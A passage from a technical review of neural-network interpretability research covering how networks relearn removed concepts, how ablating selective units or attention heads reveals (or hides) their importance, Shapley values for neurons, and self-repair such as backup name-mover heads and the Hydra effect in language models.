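- Below about 0.25, α was positive, so more training data made the damaged network's loss worse. Pan and colleagues call this phase "dementia".
- Between about 0.25 and 0.7, α was negative, and the network worked and improved with more data ("eumentia").
- Above about 0.7, α was close to zero, because the network could not learn properly in the first place ("amentia").

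Networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 worked until about 60 percent of their neurons were missing. The three phases appeared at every width and depth tested, although the boundaries between them moved. More data did not prepare a network for heavy damage unless enough neurons had also been missing during training. The rising loss in the "dementia" phase may partly reflect more confident mistakes, since accuracy there fell towards chance and changed little with more data.

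Pan and colleagues did not train any network after damaging it, so their boundaries mark where an unrepaired network fails. A network past that point might still recover with retraining. Llama 2 7B was useless immediately after losing 90 percent of its weights, but retraining restored much of its ability.

### Language models that relearn a removed concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, looked at which neurons take over after a removal. They trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They then:

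1. ranked all the neurons by how much their average activation on location names differed from their average on other words;
2. set the weights of the top half to zero;
3. retrained the model on the same task for up to eight passes through the data, and ranked the neurons again.

The numbering of their neurons suggests that they counted the entries of each layer's output vector, rather than MLP activations.

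After pruning, DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of names it finds, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes of retraining and 0.928 after eight. This recovery is unsurprising because the retraining data still contained location names. The change in which layers responded to those names is more informative. Before pruning, 22 percent of the neurons that responded strongly to location names were in layer 6, the last layer, more than in any other. After retraining, layer 6 had only 9 percent, and layer 4 had the most, having risen from 14 to 20 percent. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift to earlier layers, while in GPT-2 these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers.

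To find out what the replacement neurons had originally represented, Lo and colleagues compared the five words that activated each neuron most strongly before and after. In DistilBERT, neurons that came to respond strongly to location names had tended to respond to related words already. For example, the top words for neuron 4148 in layer 5 were originally "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes they included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had taken on the lost concept while keeping part of its old role, and had become more polysemantic, or responsive to several different things.

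This is roughly what the two-neuron example suggests, since neurons that overlap with the missing ones can replace them most easily. But the evidence is limited. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar top words whether or not they had taken over the concept, so similarity did not distinguish the replacements from other neurons. Removing the location neurons from DistilGPT2 also lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing as many random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the ranking had evidently not identified the neurons that mattered most for the task.

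Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeated the cycle of removal and retraining ten times in DistilGPT-2, each time removing features linked to false statements. Kapelko found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each removal sharply reduced the activity linked to false statements, and a few passes of training on such statements restored it. Over the ten cycles, perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko attributes this rise to the model coming to perform the same function in less efficient ways. But the study did not include a comparison that removed random features, so the training on false statements could have caused the rise instead.

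When nothing has been deleted, the original components may recover their earlier functions. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on corrupted data until it could no longer predict a number greater than a given one. Three passes of training on clean data restored the ability, largely through the same attention heads as before.

Relearning can also use traces that ordinary tests miss. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports on speech models that trained on one language and then another. They later relearned the first language, German in one example, faster than models that had started with a different language. The advantage shrank most when the researchers exchanged the earliest layers, so those layers had probably kept something useful from the first language.

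A network that scores well after retraining may have learned something new rather than recovered an old ability. In *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), researchers damaged a language model to imitate a speech disorder that impairs grammar. Before the damage, the model scored 75 percent on a grammar test. Retraining it on everyday conversations restored only part of that accuracy, but training on grammar examples raised its score to 99 percent, so it must have learned something new.

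### Labels can become false

A neuron's label describes it under one set of weights, and changing the weights can make the label false by changing either the neuron's effect or what activates it. In the two-neuron example, the remaining neuron responds to the same inputs as before, but its output weight has nearly doubled because it now supplies most of the output that the two neurons used to produce together. Only a description of its effect would be out of date. For neuron 4148, retraining changed what activated it.

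In the first version of the experiment, Kapelko reused the feature numbers from the first cycle, and perplexity jumped to 120 after one round of fine-tuning. Kapelko concluded that the fine-tuning had made the old dictionary invalid, and from then on identified the features again in each cycle.

Pruning can have the same effect, though it is harder to measure. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on models before and after pruning and counted how many features had a close match. In Gemma 3 1B, 67 percent of features had a match after the pruning method Wanda removed 30 percent of the weights, and 31 percent had one after it removed half. Rarely active features matched far more often than common ones, but this may be partly an artefact. If the two autoencoders started from the same random values, rare features would stay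 similar because training changed them little.

They also found that after Wanda removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, an existing dictionary could still reconstruct the model's activations well, and they suggest that engineers can keep using such dictionaries. But the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the old labels still describe what the features do.

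Ordinary fine-tuning often disrupts neurons less than this. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, barely changed the weights of neurons associated with false answers. *CRANE* (2026) identified neurons important for particular languages in a base version of Llama 2, then switched off the same neurons in the chat version. This still harmed the model's performance in the language in question, but the paper describes the neurons' influence as only partly preserved. A neuron's label may therefore still be accurate after fine-tuning, but anyone who relies on it, for example to monitor a model for unsafe behaviour, needs to test it again on the new weights.

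## What removing neurons reveals about their importance

If a network depends on a neuron, switching that neuron off should make the network's output worse. Researchers have used this test to check whether neurons that respond mainly to one class of input, which are the easiest to label, also matter most. The best-known results come from image classifiers, and researchers disagreed for several years about what they meant.

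### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: one with two hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit they calculated its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on frogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

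Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. If the networks relied mostly on selective units, removing those units should have raised the loss the most. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers the two were unrelated. Selective units were no more important in the ImageNet network either. They warned that methods which explain networks through highly selective units "may be misleading".

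Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units in random order, a procedure called cumulative ablation. As in their dropout experiment, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. The researchers had expected this, because a network that memorises has to store something separate for each example. It therefore uses more of its capacity, so random ablation is more likely to remove a unit it depends on.

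The same pattern appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on the real CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, across 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to removal had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Networks trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, were also more robust, and their units were less selective.

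Good networks thus seemed to depend little on any one unit, though robustness to random removals shows only that most units are dispensable on their own. This robustness can also come from storing the same information in several units, as Morcos and colleagues argued about dropout.

### Losses that an average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that removing a unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. A unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls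 lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

Each class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy was the average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 50 points on one class lowers that average by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Gains on other classes can hide the damage further. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, wrote that such gains are often large enough to leave overall accuracy unaffected. But Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains, on classes unrelated to what the unit detected, so in their networks averaging probably hid more of the damage than the gains did.

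Gains can be larger in a small network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units on MNIST. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. They suggest that training had led the network to get a few images of one digit wrong in order to get many more images of other digits right.

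For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will usually look substantial by chance alone, so it is important to compare units with random directions. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated the space back. A rotation loses no information, so if neurons were no different from other directions, removing a random direction would lower accuracy on the worst-affected class just as much as removing a unit. Removing actual units lowered accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did.

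In these networks, removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the class that suffered most. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that this relationship was statistically significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would damage most. In networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38 percent of units. That is far better than chance with 365 classes, but it was still wrong for most units.

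Removing groups of units gave clearer results. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had almost no effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also tested the reverse, keeping only the important units. They used VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places:

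| Units active in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing these four reduced the ski-resort score to 64.0 percent. On average across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units left the network close to chance on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered the score by only 3.6 points. In this case, removing units one at a time did identify a group that mattered, and its best-known members had sensible labels.

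These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy rather than accuracy on individual classes. A unit can have almost no effect on overall accuracy and still be essential to recognising bedrooms. Anyone who reports a neuron's importance therefore has to specify what it is important for.

Training can also change how much each unit matters to particular classes. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit did much less damage to any class, and far fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Dropout made these units harder to interpret, although it had appeared to make neurons easier to interpret in Srivastava and colleagues' digit networks.

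### Comparing neurons in the same layer

The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found may partly come from comparing neurons in different layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small fully connected networks and measured how much information each neuron carried about the class. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together and removed the least informative first, the network's performance fell faster than when they removed neurons at random.

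The reason was that the least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer. These neurons detect general features that provide little information about the class by themselves, but every later neuron depends on them. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer, the relationship generally reversed, and removing the most informative neurons did the most damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

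This explains only part of the dispute. The relationship within layers was weak in networks that used batch normalisation, as most of Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks did. Amjad and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively, because removing a single neuron often changed too little to measure, which they attribute to redundancy. In one layer of 500 neurons, the network stopped being able to classify images only after they removed the 250 or so most informative neurons, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

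### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos pointed out two limits of single-neuron ablation. If several neurons do the same job, removing one has little effect even when the job is essential. Ablation also removes a neuron from a network that trained with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons.

They therefore changed the training instead, by adding the average selectivity of the units to the loss:

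loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The experiment used 20 copies of an 18-layer network for each value of α, all trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without a penalty, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57 percent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 percent. With α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12 but accuracy was about the same as without a penalty, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy below that level.

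A network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy. Reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell to about 25 percent when α, the weight on the reward, was 5.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of activations. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely moved the selectivity.

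The experiments show that an image classifier can work well with little class selectivity. Selective units may still be useful in a network trained without the penalty, because the penalised network learned under different conditions and its neurons adapted to one another differently. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. A unit that detects wheels may respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so it can have a clear label and still score low. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that their results might not extend to units selective for features rather than classes.

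The role of selective neurons also changes during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

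Penalising selectivity in the early and middle parts from the start made the network learn less well and end with lower accuracy. Applying the same penalty after the first pass did almost no harm. Removing selective units also did more damage early in training than later, although in these parts of the network removing random units did even more damage throughout training. In the last part, selective units remained more important than random ones.

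Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons that appear early in training provide crude shortcuts. At the start of training the network is close to linear, so later layers can use class information from earlier ones almost directly. The selective neurons that remain in the early and middle layers would be left over from this phase. The shortcut explanation is speculative, but the experiments with the penalty show that neurons with little effect in the finished network may have been important to how it learned, which ablation after training cannot detect.

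### Why single ablations mislead

The problem with redundant neurons does not depend on selectivity or images. Suppose a network scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and its success depends on two units, A and B.

If the two neurons are redundant, either one is enough on its own. As in the earlier self-repair example, removing just one causes no drop, but removing both causes a drop of 1.

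If the two units are complementary, the network needs both. It might recognise zebras only when one unit detects stripes and the other detects the shape of a horse. Removing either unit lowers performance by 1, so the two drops add up to 2, although performance can fall by only 1 in total. Someone who tested the units one at a time would credit each with the whole result.

Let v(S) be the network's score when only the units in group S are active. If units A and B are redundant, v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1. If they are complementary, v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. In both cases, v(none) = 0. Removing A alone lowers the score by v(AB) − v(B), which measures what A adds when B is present but not what it would add without B.

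### The Shapley value

One remedy is to average what a unit adds over all the groups it could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to large image networks. For unit i in a network of n units, the Shapley value is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

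The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. There are C(n − 1, |S|) such groups of the same size as S, and dividing by this number gives each size equal total weight. Equivalently, if every unit is off at first and they are switched on one at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it comes on, taken over all possible orders.

With two units there are only two orders. If A and B are redundant, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If they are complementary, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. A's value is therefore 1/2 in both cases, and so is B's.

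The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions:

- The units' values add up to the score of the whole network (when the score with no units is 0).
- A unit that never changes the score has a value of 0.
- Two units that always add the same amount have the same value.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, so are the values.

The Shapley value avoids both errors of single ablation, because the two units always share a total of 1. But it gives the same answer for two units that can replace each other and two units that cannot work apart. The interaction term distinguishes them:

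I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For the redundant pair, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the complementary pair, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The table adds a third pair whose members each contribute half of the score independently:

| | Redundant | Independent | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
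| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The interaction also equals the drop in performance from removing A alone plus the drop from removing B alone, minus the drop from removing both. Three ablations are therefore enough to measure it for any pair.

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every possible group of units, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them from random orders. To save time, they skipped units that were switched on while the network still had too few active units to work, and focused on units that might be among the 100 most important. They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 units, and ablated each unit by fixing it at its mean.

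Removing the 10 units with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random units did not change it. A network that is robust to random removals, which Morcos and colleagues had measured, can thus still be extremely dependent on a few units. Some language models fail after losing a single weight. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network with dropout, and it withstood removals better than one trained without dropout, but removing its top 30 units still destroyed its performance.

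For four ImageNet classes, removing the units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more than removing the units that had reduced it most when removed individually. The two-unit example predicts this result if some important units are redundant, because removing only one such unit does not reduce accuracy.

Some units had negative values, which means the network did better without them. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the units with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.

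*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks whose output has many parts, such as the pixels of an image, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to select neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks. A drawback is that a neuron's Shapley value is an average that includes its effect in networks missing most of their units, which no longer work.

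### Measured interactions

Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the 20-unit layer of their MNIST network. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of removing each unit alone, as would be expected if the units were redundant. With one such pair, the network classified images of the digit 6 correctly when either unit remained, but misclassified more than half of them when both were missing. Removing a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains. Removing two other units one at a time raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 and 0.45 points, while removing both raised it by 5.16 points.

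However, accuracy can make independent units look redundant. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1.5 points, and A and B each add 1 point to this lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer is still correct. Removing both leaves a deficit of 0.5, so the answer is wrong. The interaction is −1 when measured by accuracy, as for a redundant pair, but 0 when measured by the lead, because each unit adds 1 point whether or not the other is present.

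Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are the same. Its median was 4.99 after all six were removed, while removing six random neurons usually left it near zero.

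Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting", and it can occur without any neuron taking over from another. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the scores. If six neurons each shift the scores equally in the same direction, removing all six produces about 36 times the divergence of removing one, even though they act independently. The real effect was too large for this approximation to be exact, but it still explains why removing a single neuron can look harmless when every neuron contributes.

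Measurements based on scores avoid this particular problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions between whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts that must be completed with a year later than a given one. The score was the difference between the average logits of correct and incorrect years. The third block partly compensated for the second and fourth. The pattern was similar under mean and resample ablation.

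Removing some attention heads together in the same model also does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, on a task that requires choosing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven heads, including known backups, reduced the score by 1.30, while their separate effects added up to only 0.67. The separate effects were smaller because the backups hid part of the damage through self-repair. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum.

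Conversely, removing features together can have a smaller effect than the sum of removing each one separately. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes ablations of features in a model trained on single-cell data. When three features were removed together, the effect on later features was about 59 percent of the sum of the separate effects. Of 5,000 cases, 94.1 percent fell below the sum and 0.14 percent exceeded it.

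That paper uses "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, whereas Meyes and colleagues use it for joint damage greater than the sum. Two features may be redundant because they affect the same target, so removing the second adds little, or because one can replace the other, so only removing both does damage. In the two-unit example, the first pattern corresponds to a positive interaction and the second to a negative one. A report that neurons are "redundant" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the effects of removing them separately and together.

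### Too many groups to test

Removing neurons in pairs can also fail to reveal their importance. If any one of three units can perform a function alone, removing one or two of them does not impair the network, and only removing all three shows that they matter. With k such units, every test that removes fewer than k of them finds no damage.

The 20-unit layer that Meyes and colleagues studied has 190 pairs of units and about a million possible groups. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) could examine every node and link of a small network that plays an arcade game, and compare single removals with simultaneous ones. Larger networks quickly have too many combinations to test. Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of units, and the number of possible groups has more than 5,000 digits.

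Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons, which form about 98 billion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, testing every pair on a single input would take about three years, and testing every group of three would take more than 450,000 years. The results might differ on another input.

Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, and one approach is to use activation statistics. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much information they carried jointly rather than in duplicate. Adding noise to the top quarter did more damage than adding noise to random heads, while disturbing the most redundant heads did the least damage.

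Shilov and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to that activation. They looked for neurons that often ranked highly on the same prompts, then tested these groups by ablation. Using estimates let them search ten million prompts, but this method can miss backup neurons. A backup that outputs 0 while its partner works has an estimated influence of 0, regardless of what it would do if the partner were removed.

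## Self-repair in language models: how it is measured

Researchers discovered backup components in a language model while checking whether they had missed any copies of components they already understood. They switched off all the known copies at once, and the model performed almost as well as before.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small supplies a missing name at the end of a sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus that of the other name.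 The average score was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

Three heads were mainly responsible for the last step. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads because they attended to the right name and copied it to the output. The researchers switched a head off by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This kept information about grammar and removed information about which name had appeared twice.

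With all three name movers off, the score fell by only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly raised the score and found new ones. They picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

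*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a more detailed version of the experiment, with a lower starting score. Removing the three name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise affected the score, the researchers removed the name movers again but froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The score fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because components after the backups responded to the freezing.

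The backups respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. The researchers ranked all other heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. Ranking by ordinary single ablation did so 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that harmed the score about as much as removing the name movers did, ranking the heads the same way identified the backups no better than chance.

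### Direct and total effect

To measure self-repair, researchers compare a component's direct effect on a logit with its total effect. For a component with output vector o, the direct effect is

DE = (g ⊙ o) · u / σ

Here u is the token's unembedding vector, g is the vector of learned factors in the final normalisation, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the normalisation's divisor, fixed at its value in the intact run. The direct effect excludes any effect the component has through later components.

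The total effect, which is the whole change in the logit after an ablation, breaks down as follows:

change in logit = change in the component's own direct effect + changes in later components' direct effects + effect of the changed divisor

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the right answer. Removing it takes away that 0.5. Later components also lose an input they had during training, and one would expect this to make them less useful, if it affects them at all. The logit should therefore fall by at least 0.5. If it falls by less, something later in the network must have made up part of the loss.

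### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested this expectation on a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset with the ending removed, so that the model had to supply a fact such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each of 1,209 prompts, they measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. They used resample ablation on one attention or MLP block at a time, averaging over 15 replacements.

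Contrary to expectation, the direct effect was larger than the total effect in most layers and on most prompts. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers. Ranking the blocks by direct effect would therefore give a different order from ranking them by ablation.

To see where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues measured every block's direct effect before and after ablating one block. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other later attention blocks hardly changed. Several later MLP blocks lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The Hydra effect is named after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off.

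For every ablation and prompt, they then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later blocks and compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated block. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a block with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. For attention blocks after layer 13, compensation was always smaller on average than the loss.

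When the block at layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation between prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. If later blocks always restored a tenth of the loss, the direct effect would explain 100 percent of the variation. Nearly all the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP blocks that lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation. Changes in the attention blocks contributed more when an earlier block was ablated.

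The comparison is less informative near either end of the network. Early blocks have almost no direct effect because they work through later ones, so their total effect is large for reasons unrelated to repair. The last few blocks have little after them that could respond.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise because GPT-2 was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

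### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole block is a large disturbance, and both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed one attention head at a time while the model processed ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text on which it had trained, and repeated the experiment with other sizes of Pythia, with GPT-2 and with Llama-7B. Each ablation replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measured the logit of the correct next token and defined

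self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. On unrelated text it contributes almost nothing to this particular token, so the ablation changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same head could give other results:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
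|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No response, or responses that cancel out |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the logit is higher without the head |

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many of the later-layer heads in every model family they tested. The repair was partial on average, so removing a head still lowered the logit a little. But for the same head, repair could be negligible on one token and complete on another. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but that effect had no clear relationship with how the logit changed when the head was removed.

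This variation makes it hard to state self-repair as a percentage. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token, and ablating it raises the logit by 0.1. Self-repair is then 0.11, or 1,100 percent of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore concentrated on the 2 percent of tokens for which each head had the highest direct effect. When they calculated percentages, they counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 100 as 100. This keeps extreme values out of the average but introduces a bias, because random variation around zero would then average to a positive number.

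The formula also gives only the net result of all later changes. If one later component raises the logit by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the measured self-repair is zero. And the formula is of little use for a head that works entirely through later heads. Such a head has no direct effect to restore, so any fall in the logit counts as negative self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also observed some of GPT-2's backup heads copying names in more general text. The label "backup" therefore describes what these heads do in Wang and colleagues' sentences, and someone who studied them on other text might reasonably call them name movers.

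All three studies removed attention heads or whole blocks rather than single neurons, so they cannot show how often a network makes up for the loss of one neuron. Rushing and Nanda did measure how individual neurons in the last MLP block responded to the loss of a head. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron often made up for more than a tenth of the head's direct effect.

### Low ablation scores without self-repair

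A component can look important in one test and unimportant in another even when no other component changes its behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which inserting a component's value from a different prompt reverses the network's decision, but ablating the component does not.

Zeroing a component can leave a network's answer unchanged even without self-repair. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. Zeroing either component leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still "yes". Each component then looks dispensable, as it would with self-repair, even though the other one did not change. Now suppose each component has the value −2 on a prompt where the answer is "no". Inserting that value for one of them gives 1 − 2 = −1 and changes the answer. Evidence of self-repair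 therefore has to show that later components changed, as McGrath and colleagues' recordings do.

A component's measured importance also depends on the direction of the test. Researchers can run a model on a normal prompt and insert one component's output from a corrupted prompt, or run it on the corrupted prompt and restore one component's normal output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares how the two procedures rank attention heads by importance. On the task of choosing the right name, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. When the corrupted prompts swapped the two names instead, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92.

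Neither procedure gives a complete list of the heads that matter. The first underrates the backup heads because the name movers are still working. The second underrates heads that help only when other heads are also working, such as those that detect a repeated name.

The same paper describes a case in which the remaining heads made the damage worse instead of repairing it. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads as responsible for the task, including the name movers and their backups. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from the corrupted prompts lowered the score by 3.68, which was less than replacing only those 26 did. With the 26 replaced, the other 118 must therefore have been lowering the score overall.

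### Tests in newer models

Self-repair also occurs in more recent models, although the evidence is patchy. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports that attention scores compensated for one another in five small models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These scores determine how strongly a head attends to each earlier token.

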